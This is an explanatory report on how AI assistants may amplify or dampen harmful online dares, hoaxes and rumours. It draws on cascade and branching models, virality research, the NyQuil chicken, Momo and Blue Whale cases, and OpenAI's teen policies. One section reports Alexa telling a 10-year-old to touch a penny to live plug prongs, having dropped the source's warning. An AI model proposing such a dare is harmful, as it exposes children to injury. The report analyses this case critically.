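# AI assistants and the spread of harmful trends online: dares, hoaxes and hateful memes

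## How harmful content spreads online and where an assistant comes in

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Alexa, that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them for homework, code and letters, and also bring them whatever is going round on social media. Some of that material does harm, such as dares that injure the people who try them, hoaxes that frighten parents, false rumours about a shooting or an election, and memes that spread contempt for a group. An assistant's answer may weaken such a trend, strengthen it or have little effect on it.

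The cinnamon challenge, a dare from the early 2010s to swallow a spoonful of ground cinnamon without water, can end in choking. One user who has seen a clip might ask an assistant what the challenge is and whether it is safe. Another might want a new version with a different spice and a funnier script. A third might have filmed an attempt and want a caption and hashtags that will get it seen. These are requests to *explain*, *remake* and *spread* a trend, and most requests about trends are one of these or a mixture. The purpose is often unclear from the wording, because a worried parent, a teacher preparing a lesson and a fourteen-year-old about to try the dare can all type the same question.

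Who sees the reply also matters. A private assistant answers only the person asking, as ChatGPT does in an ordinary chat. A public assistant posts its answer where others can read it, as Grok does when a user tags it under a post on X. A public answer may reach anywhere from one reader to everyone who opens the thread, and it is a new post that people can quote, screenshot and share.

### Copying: the information cascade

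Peer pressure is part of the reason sensible people join in with something foolish. But Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that copying can take over even among people who feel no pressure and only want to make the right choice.

In their model, people decide one after another whether to do something that is equally likely, beforehand, to be worth doing or not. Each person has a private signal, a hint about whether it is worth doing, which is right 70% of the time in the version used here. Everyone can see what earlier people did, but not the hints they had.

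Ana goes first and follows her hint. Suppose it is favourable and she joins in. Ben sees this. If his own hint is also favourable, he joins; if it is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he joins. Cleo has now seen two people go ahead, and their choices outweigh even an unfavourable hint, so she joins whatever her hint is. Her choice therefore gives the next person, Dev, no new information. He is in the same position as Cleo and joins too, as does everyone after him. This run of people copying earlier choices and ignoring their own hints is called an information cascade. If Ana and Ben had made opposite choices, Cleo would have been in Ana's position. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), states that a lead of two choices in either direction starts a cascade, and that such a lead is certain to arise eventually.

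The cascade can easily be wrong. If hints are right 70% of the time, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give a 59.5% chance of a correct cascade after only two people, a 19.5% chance of a wrong one, and a 21% chance that none has begun. If none has begun, the next two people face the same odds, and so on, until the chances settle at about 75% for a correct cascade and 25% for a wrong one. A person deciding alone with one hint would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of thousands does hardly better. This is because its behaviour reflects only the hints of the first one or two people. If people could see each other's hints as well as choices, a large crowd would almost never go wrong.

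Because a cascade rests on so little information, it is also easy to break. Someone who understands how the cascade formed should be about 75% confident that joining is right, whether twenty people have joined or twenty million. If a health agency then publishes a warning that is right only 70% of the time, confidence falls to about 57%. A person whose own hint is unfavourable drops further, to about 36%, and declines, while a person with a favourable hint still joins. Choices carry information again, and the blind copying ends. A more credible warning, right 90% of the time, lowers confidence to about 25%, so even people with a favourable hint decline. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that a public signal weaker than one person's private hint can break a long cascade. They also calculated that, with hints that are right 75% of the time, the chance that the thousandth person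 is in a correct cascade is 81% without any public information, 86% with an average of one public release along the way, and 98% with ten.

The signal must be public. A private assistant that tells one user the dare is dangerous gives only that user better information. In the model, this could still matter, because a better-informed person who arrives late tends to act on what they know, and the people after them can see it. On a video platform, later viewers mostly cannot see when an assistant has talked someone out of a dare, because the videos show people who tried the cinnamon and those who decided against it posted nothing.

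Releasing information early can also do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which a very noisy public signal, released before anyone has chosen, leaves some people worse off because it makes early choices less informative to those who come later. For this reason they doubt that health authorities should rush out sketchy findings, and they mention the fad for oat bran. A popular assistant is in a similar position when it answers questions about something that happened an hour ago. The Bikhchandani model is also based on the assumption that people's hints are independent, but if thousands of users get theirs from the same assistant, one error reaches all of them at once.

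The model covers only people who join in because they think others know something. Teenagers also take dares for attention or because the dares are dangerous, and a warning makes some of them more interested.

### Reposting: the reproduction number

How far a clip travels once somebody has made it is a different question, and a short sum answers a good part of it. Let R, the reproduction number, be the average number of further posts that one post leads to. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. A first post leads on average to R reposts, each of those leads to R more, which makes R² in the next round, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is

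1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 5 posts at R = 0.8, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the clip spreads until there are no new people to reach. Mathematicians call this a branching process. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) applies it to Twitter (now X) by treating each post as a particle and its reposts as that particle's offspring. It takes the number of offspring from real data on true rumours, false rumours and other posts.

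Suppose a clip has an R of 0.9, and a correction makes people who see it half as likely to share the clip. How much the correction reduces sharing depends almost entirely on how many of the clip's viewers see it.

| Share of viewers who see the correction | R becomes | Expected total of posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8955 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.855 | 6.9 |
| Half | 0.675 | 3.1 |
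| All | 0.45 | 1.8 |

If the correction reaches one viewer in a hundred, it removes less than half a post out of ten. A much weaker correction that cuts sharing by only a tenth, but reaches every viewer, brings the total down from ten posts to 5.3. Reach matters far more than persuasiveness here. This is the main reason to expect private explanations, however good, to do little to slow the spread, and to take more interest in public ones.

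Small increases in R change the total just as sharply. If better captions raised everyone's R by 5%, from 0.9 to 0.945, the expected total would rise from 10 posts to 18. Making every copy of an already contagious item slightly more likely to spread adds more posts than making a few copies much more likely to spread.

This calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold in a real case. It assumes that the people who see the correction are typical viewers. The effect would be even smaller if those who ask an assistant about a clip already doubt it and would not have shared it anyway, and larger if they were about to share it. The correction also has to arrive in time, since it cannot undo earlier reposts. And ten is an average, with most clips getting no reposts and a few getting thousands.

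### What large cascades look like

In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) measured how unequally content spreads. They followed links to news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. Users introduced these links about a billion separate times, and for each introduction the researchers built a tree showing who had picked up the link from whom. When a user credited no one, they assumed the link came from the most recent friend to have posted it. They estimated that the whole procedure was 95% accurate. The average tree contained 1.3 posts, which gives an R of about 0.23 by the formula above. Roughly one tree in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

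Goel and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the rare large cascades had grown. A clip can reach ten thousand people because one celebrity posts it to an enormous following, which is a broadcast, or because it passes from friend to friend through many generations, which is what people usually mean by "going viral". To tell these apart, they defined *structural virality* as the average number of steps along the sharing tree between every pair of people in it. In a pure broadcast, everyone is one step from the source and two steps from each other, so the measure is close to 2. It is much higher for long branching chains.

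Large cascades were mostly broadcasts. For pictures and videos, the median structural virality stayed below 3 even among cascades of 10,000 reposts or more. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, and news rose from about 3 for cascades of 100 posts to just under 8 for the largest. Size and structural virality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Goel and colleagues found every mixture of broadcast and person-to-person spread in individual cascades, but if any one factor went with popularity, it was the size of the largest single broadcast.

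They then simulated contagion on an artificial network of 25 million accounts, a few of which have vast followings. A reproduction number of about 0.5 was enough to match how often large cascades occur on Twitter and what they look like on average. An earlier estimate, from chain letters, was 0.99. An item can therefore become a hit without being contagious in the epidemic sense, if it happens to reach an account with a large following. The 0.9 in the worked example describes an unusually contagious item.

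The same help from an assistant can have very different consequences depending on who asks for it, which the assistant usually doesn't know. A caption written for an ordinary user almost never spreads, but the same caption reaches a large audience when someone with five million followers posts it.

These data come from Twitter fifteen years ago, when what users saw depended largely on which accounts they followed. They also count reposts of a link, and reposting takes one click. A dare spreads partly through people performing it and filming the result, which takes more effort and produces a new video each time.

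### Whether falsehood spreads differently

The best-known study of false news is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They collected claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, searched Twitter from 2006 to 2017 for replies linking to those investigations, and traced each reply to the post it answered and that post's retweets. This gave about 126,000 cascades, spread by some 3 million people. The fact-checkers agreed on the verdicts in 95 to 98% of cases.

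Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread further than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that first posted it. People who spread false stories had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, and bots sped up both kinds equally, so neither popular accounts nor bots explain the difference. The researchers suggest novelty as an explanation, but do not claim to have shown that it causes the retweeting. They compared rumours with what about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours resembled it less than the true ones did.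 Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust.

The sample includes claims only if a fact-checker chose to investigate them and someone then posted a link to the fact-check in a reply. It therefore compares contested rumours that turned out true with contested rumours that turned out false, and contains very little everyday accurate news.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, went back to the same data with a simple objection. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones whatever they are about, so if false stories have larger cascades, they will look deeper and broader for that reason alone. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. (They ran the same check on the data of Goel and colleagues, and there the differences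 between petitions, news, pictures and videos survived.)

Juul's lecture slides, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explain the reasoning behind this. In the standard models of contagion, a higher R makes large cascades more likely, but it doesn't change how likely each shape is among cascades of the same size. Matching on size therefore removes the effect of R. If no difference in shape remains, the two kinds of story probably spread by the same process and differ in how contagious they are.

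Two popular proposals for curbing false news were to restrain accounts with huge followings and to flag stories that had passed through long chains of people. Ugander told Stanford News, in *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), that both would be ineffective because they would slow true and false news alike. He preferred measures that make a false story less contagious, such as asking people to think about accuracy before they share, and compared these to wearing masks in a pandemic. An assistant that explains a rumour to someone about to repost it is a measure of this kind, though it has the reach problem shown in the table.

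The reanalysis does not settle everything. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examines individual retweets instead of whole cascades, and finds that false rumours keep their advantage after controlling for cascade size. The advantage grows with each step away from the original post and shrinks somewhat as the rumour ages. This suggests that people far down the chain treat a false rumour differently, which a single constant R cannot capture. False rumours also last longer. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, they averaged about 150 hours from first post to last, compared with 72 for true ones. A correction posted on the second day can therefore still prevent some sharing.

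Dares and memes are neither true nor false, so the 70% does not carry over to them. The role of infectiousness probably does.

### What the feed adds

In the branching picture, each person passes a post to their followers. But on today's platforms, a ranking algorithm selects which posts a user sees, including many from accounts the user has never followed.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment was completed by 4,965 people, several hundred of whom also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each feed would show them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 1,836 reposts on average, against 453 in the chronological feed. The medians, 137 and 8, are perhaps more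 informative. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

The repost counts show that the algorithm selects posts that are already popular, but part of that popularity will have come from earlier selection by the same algorithm. The experiment does not show how many reposts a post would have got without ranking. Still, the feed clearly gives more exposure to whatever people already react to, and a user who sees a rumour there is less likely to see a news outlet's account of it nearby.

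Switching off an algorithmic feed may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues also found that users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards more conservative views on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Those who moved the other way did not shift back. They think this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to, though they cannot rule out that the two groups differed to begin with.

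Deliberate changes to ranking have had small effects so far. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 people install an extension. For those outside the control group, it reordered Facebook, X and Reddit on their desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election, using five different rankings. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and news knowledge did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues chose mostly to promote good content because, they note, earlier research found that few users see much misleading content. If most people never see a harmful trend, an average over all users will look tiny even where the harm to a few is grave.

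Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, separate two things that R combines: what people see, and what they do when they see it. They fitted a model to five years of Italian retweets of politicians and news outlets, and used it to simulate three measures: accuracy prompts, "prebunking" (teaching people in advance how misleading content works) and a switch to a chronological feed. The first two target behaviour. All three reduced retweeting a little, but only the chronological feed also spread people's attention over more accounts and made the audiences less separate. The result comes from a simulation, and they did not measure harm, but the distinction is useful for thinking about assistants. A private assistant influences what people do, while a public one, or one that helps a user get a post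 seen, can also change what others see.

These studies measure sharing, and in two cases attitudes, on platforms where people and ranking algorithms spread the content. None of them had people use a chat assistant.

### Items made, spread per item, harm per view

The total harm a trend does can be written as a product:

total harm = items made × spread per item × harm per view.

Items are the clips, pictures or posts that people create. Spread per item is the number of views each one gets, including views of reposts. Harm per view is the average damage one view does, such as an injury, a false belief or a person driven offline by abuse.

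Suppose, hypothetically, that people have made 500 clips of a dare, each clip gets 2,000 views, and one view in 500,000 leads to an injury, for an expected total of two injuries. If an assistant privately explains the danger to one viewer in a hundred and halves that viewer's risk, the expected number falls to 1.99. If another assistant instead helps people make 50 more clips with the same reach, it rises to 2.2. With these numbers, helping to make more clips does twenty times as much harm as explaining the danger does good.

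That conclusion depends on who asks the assistant. If every viewer who was about to try the dare consulted it first, the same explanation would prevent one injury out of two, and explaining would be by far the more important of the two. Working out the answer for a real trend requires knowing whether the people at risk are the people who ask, and there is little evidence on that. The three quantities also affect one another. Fifty extra clips may take some of their views from the first 500, and a funnier version may spread further while persuading fewer people to copy it.

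An assistant can affect the number of harmful items, the views each one gets and the harm done per view. Requests to remake content mostly affect the number of items, because an image or a script that once took an evening and some skill now takes a minute. Refusing lowers that number only if the user then gives up. Requests to spread content affect views per item, through captions, hashtags, translations and advice on timing. A public reply can also raise views if it draws attention to a post that was fading, or lower them if readers see a correction before they repost. Explanations mainly affect harm per view. A clear account of what cinnamon does to the lungs lowers it, careless instructions raise it, and a confident wrong answer about a rumour can convince a reader who had doubted it.

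An assistant *amplifies* a trend if total harm is higher than it would have been without the assistant, and *dampens* it if the total is lower. Without the assistant, people could still find, make and share the same content in other ways. A teenager who gets no answer about the cinnamon challenge can type the same words into a search engine and find news stories, medical advice and the clips themselves. An assistant therefore changes very little, for better or worse, by repeating or declining to repeat information that is already in the top search result. Someone who wants a new meme can use image editors and template sites, so the assistant contributes by reducing the time and skill needed and by drawing in people who would not otherwise have bothered. A post made without an assistant still enters a feed that favours whatever is already popular.

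Researchers can rarely observe what would have happened without the assistant's help, so they approximate it with a control group that talked to the assistant about something else, the same question put to a search engine, or a count of the items people made in the weeks before a tool came out.

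## NyQuil chicken, Momo and Blue Whale: when warnings spread what they warn about

In the cascade model, a credible public warning can stop a run of foolish copying. But everyone in that model already knows about the dare and is deciding whether to join in. A real warning also reaches people who had never heard of the dare, and some of them look it up.

### NyQuil chicken

NyQuil chicken is a joke recipe that uses NyQuil, an American cold medicine, as a sauce. Weekman and Cao's BuzzFeed News report, *The FDA's Warning About NyQuil Chicken Resulted In Around 7,000 Searches* (2022), describes it as an old in-joke from the message board 4chan. MPR News' *Please don't cook chicken in NyQuil, the FDA asks TikTok users* (2022) quotes a man who tweeted a picture of the dish in 2017 and thinks he started the joke. It resurfaced every year or two. Snopes' *The 'NyQuil Chicken Challenge' Prompted an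 FDA Warning* describes a 2020 video in which the cook calls for "four-thirds" of a bottle and turns the chicken with a hair straightener. In January 2022 a few videos got some news coverage, then interest faded again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then issued a statement, dated 15 September 2022, saying that a recent video challenge encouraged people to cook chicken in NyQuil. It warned that boiling a medicine can make it much more concentrated, and that breathing the vapour alone could deliver a high dose and hurt the lungs. An FDA spokesperson told Weekman and Cao that the agency had seen trends promoting the misuse of medicines, but gave no examples.

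TikTok told the reporters that users searched the app for NyQuil chicken five times on 14 September, the day before the statement. By 21 September it had recorded around 7,000 searches. Techdirt's *FDA Streisands NyQuil Chicken Into Being A Thing* drew the popular conclusion that the agency had created the trend it was warning about.

The figures support a weaker claim, because they count searches rather than attempts. Snopes found no evidence that more than a few people had ever cooked the dish, and Truth or Fiction, another fact-checking site, found a single video of it, plainly a joke. TikTok told Fox News that the challenge was not trending there. Many of the 7,000 searches probably came from people who had read the news and were curious.

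TikTok's figures also cannot separate the effect of the FDA's warning from that of the press coverage. Truth or Fiction dates the wave of news stories to 20 September, five days after the date on the statement and one day before TikTok's second count. Daily counts for the days in between might have shown whether the statement had any effect before journalists picked it up. The starting point was also unusually low. Google searches for NyQuil chicken jumped on 20 September too, but they had peaked higher in January, when a few videos and some news stories were enough to drive them up without an FDA warning.

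When a dare is real, searches for it and injuries from it can rise together. The American Academy of Pediatrics cites research on four challenges to swallow Benadryl (an allergy medicine), Tide Pods (laundry capsules), cinnamon or nutmeg. Peaks in Google searches for these challenges coincided with more cases reported to US poison centres. This is only a correlation, since the same videos may have prompted both the searching and the swallowing. For NyQuil chicken, the FDA mentioned no injuries. The warning and its coverage clearly raised the number of people who saw the joke, but the harm per view seems to have stayed close to zero.

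### Momo and Blue Whale

NyQuil chicken is something a person could actually cook. A *hoax challenge*, by contrast, is a supposed dangerous game that hardly anyone plays. It spreads mainly through warnings about it, and the harm it does is mostly fear.

Momo was a photograph of a Japanese sculpture with a staring woman's face. The story was that Momo appeared in children's videos or messaged children on WhatsApp, and told them to hurt themselves. Full Fact's *The "Momo challenge" is an online hoax fuelled by media coverage* (2019) found no clear evidence that this had happened to any child, in Britain or abroad, and traced how the British panic grew.

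On 20 February 2019 the *Manchester Evening News* ran a story about the Momo challenge based on one mother's comment in a local Facebook group. The *Mirror* followed within hours, and the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Star* the next day. On 25 February the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a warning that described the challenge as real, citing "media reports" as evidence while acknowledging that nobody had reported a case to the police. Journalists then treated the police warning as confirmation. By 27 February, three of the six most popular UK news stories on Facebook were about Momo, and the *Mirror* alone published at least 30 articles in three days.

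This closely resembles an information cascade, with institutions in the place of teenagers. The police had received no reports themselves, which hinted that the story was false, but they gave more weight to the newspaper coverage. A school that saw both the press and the police taking Momo seriously might reasonably have thought it had two independent sources, when the police had relied on the press.

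Many schools emailed parents, and some held assemblies. One parent told Full Fact that their son, who was at primary school, had never heard of Momo before the assembly and came home saying that people on the internet would try to make him do something dangerous in the night. Phippen and Bond, two British professors who study online safety, report nearly 35,000 searches for "momo" by the end of that week, a rise of 45,000% that implies fewer than 80 searches the week before. Their report, *Digital Ghost Stories*, concludes that such warnings raise curiosity and drive traffic to the content that worries people. As with NyQuil chicken, some of those searching will have been anxious parents.

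Blue Whale was an earlier story about a game of fifty tasks ending in suicide. In *Blue Whale*, a BBC investigation, Adeane (2019) traces its fame to a May 2016 article in the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*, which suggested that so-called curators were setting the tasks in online groups and estimated that 130 children might have died. A journalist at the news site Meduza traced that number to a bereaved father who had collected cases from the press and other open sources. The article's author rejects this and says the number rested on the conclusions of more than 200 parents. Neither police nor journalists have proved that any death was linked to the groups. In 2019, several British outlets still attributed the same 130 deaths to Momo (The Irish Times, *Viral 'Momo challenge' is a malicious hoax, say charities*).

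The Russian folklorist Alexandra Arkhipova and her colleagues joined Blue Whale groups online to look for the "curators" who supposedly ran the game. They found children aged 12 to 14 who had read or heard about the game and were acting it out for other young people, who were waiting for a game that never began. The publicity had therefore prompted children to create new versions of Blue Whale as well as spreading the existing story. The story did have some basis in fact. A young man pleaded guilty in 2017 to inciting suicide and went to prison for three years. His friends say he had been posting shocking material to attract followers for his music.

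Bada and Clayton (2020), in *Online Suicide Games*, found the same pattern more widely. They reviewed news reports from 2015 to 2019 and searched police websites for warnings. Two English police forces had alerted parents to Blue Whale while saying they knew of no one in their counties who had taken part. Bada and Clayton conclude that official warnings promote these challenges and drive young people to seek them out. They have good evidence that warnings promote the challenges, but their only evidence that young people then seek them out is five interviews with teachers, child-protection experts and charity staff. They did not measure what children did.

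### What the warnings contained

*Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* (Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 60 videos that YouTube returned for "blue whale challenge", 1,112 of the top comments under them, and 150 Twitter posts. Two researchers sorted everything by theme. Raising awareness or discouraging participation was a theme of 83% of the videos and 69% of the tweets. Among the comments, however, 48% criticised or mocked the challenge or the people said to have taken part, and 16% described personal experiences or asked how to play.

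They then checked each video against nine guidelines from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center on how to discuss suicide without encouraging it. Most of the videos did badly, despite their good intentions:

| What the video did | Share of the 60 videos |
|---|---|
| Left out effective treatments for mental health problems | 90% |
| Left out where to find help | 78% |
| Described victims or methods in too much detail | 75% |
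| Made suicide seem common | 67% |

The popular videos were no safer. The 20 most-viewed videos had 46 million of the 47 million views, and half of these videos broke at least six of the nine guidelines. Only two followed seven or more. YouTube required age verification for five of the 60.

Khasawneh and colleagues argue that such videos could contribute to contagion, in which vulnerable people imitate the self-harm they see. They base this on earlier research on newspapers, film and television, and did not study anyone who watched the videos. Their results do show that a post can oppose a challenge throughout and still describe it in detail, without telling distressed viewers where to get help.

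### The TikTok survey and its warning policy

In 2021 TikTok paid for a survey of more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. Evans, the company's head of safety policy in Europe, announced the results in *Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok* (2021). Teenagers rated the risk of an online challenge they had recently seen, describing 48% of these challenges as safe, 32% as involving some risk but still safe, 14% as risky and dangerous, and 3% as very dangerous. Only 0.3% of teenagers said they had taken part in one they considered very dangerous.

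Hoaxes affected a far larger share of those who saw them. Among teenagers who had seen hoaxes about suicide or self-harm, 31% reported a negative effect, and 63% of that group said it was on their mental health, or about one in five of everyone exposed. The 0.3% who had tried a very dangerous challenge is a share of all teenagers, while the 31% is a share of only those who had seen a hoax. But if more than about 1% of teenagers had seen one, then more had felt harm from a fake challenge than had tried a very dangerous real one. These harms differ in kind, and one serious injury may outweigh many cases of distress.

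All these numbers warrant some caution. A brand consultancy ran the survey online, and Global News' *TikTok survey finds 'hoax challenges' are scaring teens* notes that it came without a margin of error. TikTok stood to benefit from a low figure for dangerous challenges, and a teenager who has tried a dare may be reluctant to call it very dangerous. Even if the 0.3% figure is accurate, it amounts to 3,000 people in every million.

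The answers about warnings help explain why hoaxes spread. Fewer than a third of teenagers recognised the hoaxes as clearly fake. Only 22% of teenagers who had shared one on social media believed it was harmful, as did 19% of parents who had shared one. According to Internet Matters' *TikTok explores effective responses to dangerous online challenges*, this is partly because they thought passing it on helped others. Parents were more careful at home, and 56% would not mention a self-harm hoax unless their teenager raised it first. For 37% of parents, hoaxes were hard to discuss without arousing interest in them.

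TikTok already removed the hoaxes themselves. After the survey, Evans announced that it would also remove "alarmist warnings" that treat a self-harm hoax as real, but would leave up posts that try to calm people and give accurate information. The company's later guidance, *Online challenges*, tells users not to pass on warnings at all, because sharing exposes more people to a hoax and makes it seem more credible. *Advice for schools*, from the Welsh Government's education site Hwb, similarly tells schools not to name a challenge when they write to parents. TikTok can only remove warnings from its own app, though, and Momo spread in Britain through newspapers, Facebook and school emails.

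### What feeds and searches show to minors

A warning that named a dangerous challenge would add little to children's exposure if they already saw such challenges constantly in their feeds. Two recent audits measured how much harmful material TikTok shows to young accounts, but neither measured challenges or hoaxes separately.

Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, set up 20 automated accounts in Italy, half aged 13 and half just over 18. Fewer than 10% of the videos in either group's feed were harmful. When they searched for terms linked to harm, the share rose to about 28%, again with almost no difference between the ages.

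*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) reports a larger audit in France, Italy and Sweden, using accounts with user ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. When the 13-year-old accounts only scrolled, 24% to 28% of the videos were harmful. Searches for terms such as "dangerous challenges", "casino" or "drugs" returned 35% to 56% harmful videos across all ages, with no visible block or warning. After the searches, the feeds returned to roughly what they had been.

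The two audits disagree widely about Italian 13-year-olds, probably in large part because their methods differ. Xue and colleagues had an AI model judge videos from written descriptions alone, while Saffari and Pierri's model also received still frames and a transcript. That model agreed only moderately with human reviewers. In the later study, "harmful" covers 13 categories, of which sexually suggestive videos are the largest. Scripts also ran the accounts, so the scrolling did not reflect a child's interests or friends.

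Both audits still found that searching usually turns up more harmful material than scrolling. A warning that leads a curious child to search for a trend can therefore expose them to more of it than their feed would have.

### Why a private answer differs from a public warning

Suppose 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils have heard of a dangerous dare, and each pupil who knows of it has the same small chance of trying it. If the head teacher warns everyone, 20 times as many pupils will know about the dare, so the warning will reduce the expected number of attempts only if it cuts each pupil's risk by more than 95%. If 900 pupils had already heard of the dare, a cut of just over 10% would be enough. In general, when a share *s* of the audience already knows, a public warning has to cut individual risk by more than 1 − *s* to reduce the expected number of attempts.

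Assuming equal risk is a simplification, because pupils who found the dare themselves are probably keener to try it than those who first hear of it in assembly. That difference makes a warning easier to justify. But the calculation still shows why an announcement that is sensible when every teenager knows the dare can be reckless when almost nobody does. With a hoax, where fear is the main harm, an announcement that treats the story as real may increase both the harm to each person and the number of people affected.

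A private assistant that answers "What is the Momo challenge?" is in a different position because the person asking already knows the name. This makes *s* effectively 1, so any reduction in risk or fear is a gain. TikTok's objection that passing on warnings exposes more people does not apply. Refusing to answer would not undo the exposure and could send a worried child to a search engine. However, the answer does not help the pupils who never ask.

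This argument is an inference from how warnings spread through schools and newspapers. The papers by Khasawneh and colleagues and by Bada and Clayton, like the TikTok survey, predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and none measured what assistants say about hoax challenges or what users do afterwards.

It also fails in several situations. An assistant may propose a dare when a child asks for something fun to do, as Amazon's Alexa did in 2021 with the penny challenge. A parent who asks which challenges are going round among teenagers may get a list of names that are new to them, and some parents will pass it on. If an app sends the same list to millions of people in a daily digest, it publicises the challenges as the news coverage of September 2022 did.

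Someone who has heard of Blue Whale may not know the tasks, so an answer that lists them gives too much detail, as three-quarters of the YouTube videos did. The guidelines that Khasawneh and colleagues used suit an assistant well. They call for leaving out methods and personal details, explaining that suicide is preventable, and saying where to find help.

An assistant can also be wrong about whether a challenge exists. On 26 February 2019, an assistant that summarised search results would have found dozens of articles and a police statement that agreed about Momo. Counting them as independent confirmation would have repeated the schools' mistake. A better answer would have traced the articles to their source and reported that the police had no cases. The opposite error is at least as dangerous. The FDA also issued a warning about the Benadryl challenge of 2020, which, according to Snopes,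 was allegedly tied to at least one death and three hospital admissions. An assistant that had learned to dismiss every alarming challenge as a moral panic would have falsely reassured a teenager about a drug overdose.

A private assistant may be most likely to spread a hoax when a well-meaning parent asks it to write a warning for the class group chat. The request looks like a safety measure, but the warning would spread the hoax, and a fluent, urgent message with the name in the first line would spread it further. The assistant could instead tell the parent what evidence there is for the story. If there is none, the useful draft is a short note that leaves out the name and asks families to talk with their children about frightening things they see online.

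## Dangerous dares: Alexa's penny challenge and today's chatbots for young people

In December 2021 a 10-year-old girl asked Alexa, the voice assistant on her family's Amazon Echo speaker, for a challenge. Alexa replied with one it had found on the web, which was to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a plug in a live socket. Metal across live prongs causes a short circuit, which can burn or shock a person and start a fire. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted a picture of the reply on Twitter on 26 December, and it went viral.

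The dare was nearly two years old by then. CNN's *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (2021) dates the "penny challenge" to TikTok in 2020 and quotes a fire captain in Provo, Utah, who had posted a video warning against it in January of that year.

### How Alexa lost the warning

Alexa took its answer from an article written to alarm parents. Arab News reported that the headline, on the site Our Community Now, began "Watch Out, Parents". Alexa read aloud the sentence describing the dare but not the next one, which explained that the sparks were supposed to bring internet fame and added in brackets that readers should obviously not attempt it.

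Amazon did not explain how its software picked the excerpt, but the software probably matched the words of the girl's request for a challenge to web pages, then looked for a short passage that read like an answer. A sentence that opened with "The challenge is simple" and listed the steps was close to a perfect match. The warning was in a separate sentence that didn't read like an answer, and it was probably left out with the rest of the article because spoken replies have to be brief. Software that works this way can treat an article condemning a dare and an article recommending it as equally good sources. Alexa named the website, which probably made the suggestion sound more respectable.

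Amazon first sent Livdahl a stock reply on Twitter with an apology and a contact link. It then told the BBC and CNN that it had fixed the error quickly after learning of it, but did not say what it had changed or how many other people had heard the same answer. The second omission is more important, since other Echo speakers could well have given the same reply to the same request until the fix.

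The girl asked for an idea without naming a dare, and Alexa introduced her to the penny challenge. She was not asking it to explain, remake or spread a trend. Alexa's answer exposed one more person to the dare, and leaving out the warning increased the likely harm. Neither news report mentions an injury.

As with NyQuil chicken, coverage of the dare also spread it. CNN and Arab News printed Alexa's sentence in full, and Livdahl's picture showed all of it too. More people almost certainly learned about the penny challenge from the story than from Alexa, although CNN's readers also got the fire captain's warning.

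Today's chatbots write their own answers instead of reading out a single excerpt, so they are more likely to keep a warning from the source. They can still drop it when they condense several web pages into two lines.

### The rules written since

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mentions dangerous challenges in several documents, including the usage policies that bind its users. An earlier wording of those policies, which *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* repeats, listed "dangerous challenges for minors" among the forbidden uses. Read literally, that might have covered a teacher preparing a lesson on the subject. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, instead forbids "promoting or facilitating dangerous challenges" to minors. *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes on children and teenagers as a clarification, and the new verbs do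 make it clearer that explaining a dare is allowed.

OpenAI's 2025 policy statement, the Teen Safety Blueprint, says its models should not instruct, encourage or facilitate dangerous stunts. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to act. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what to expect. The company asks its models to take extra care with "dangerous activities and substances" and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When a conversation becomes risky, the models should set firmer limits, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to talk to someone they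 trust.

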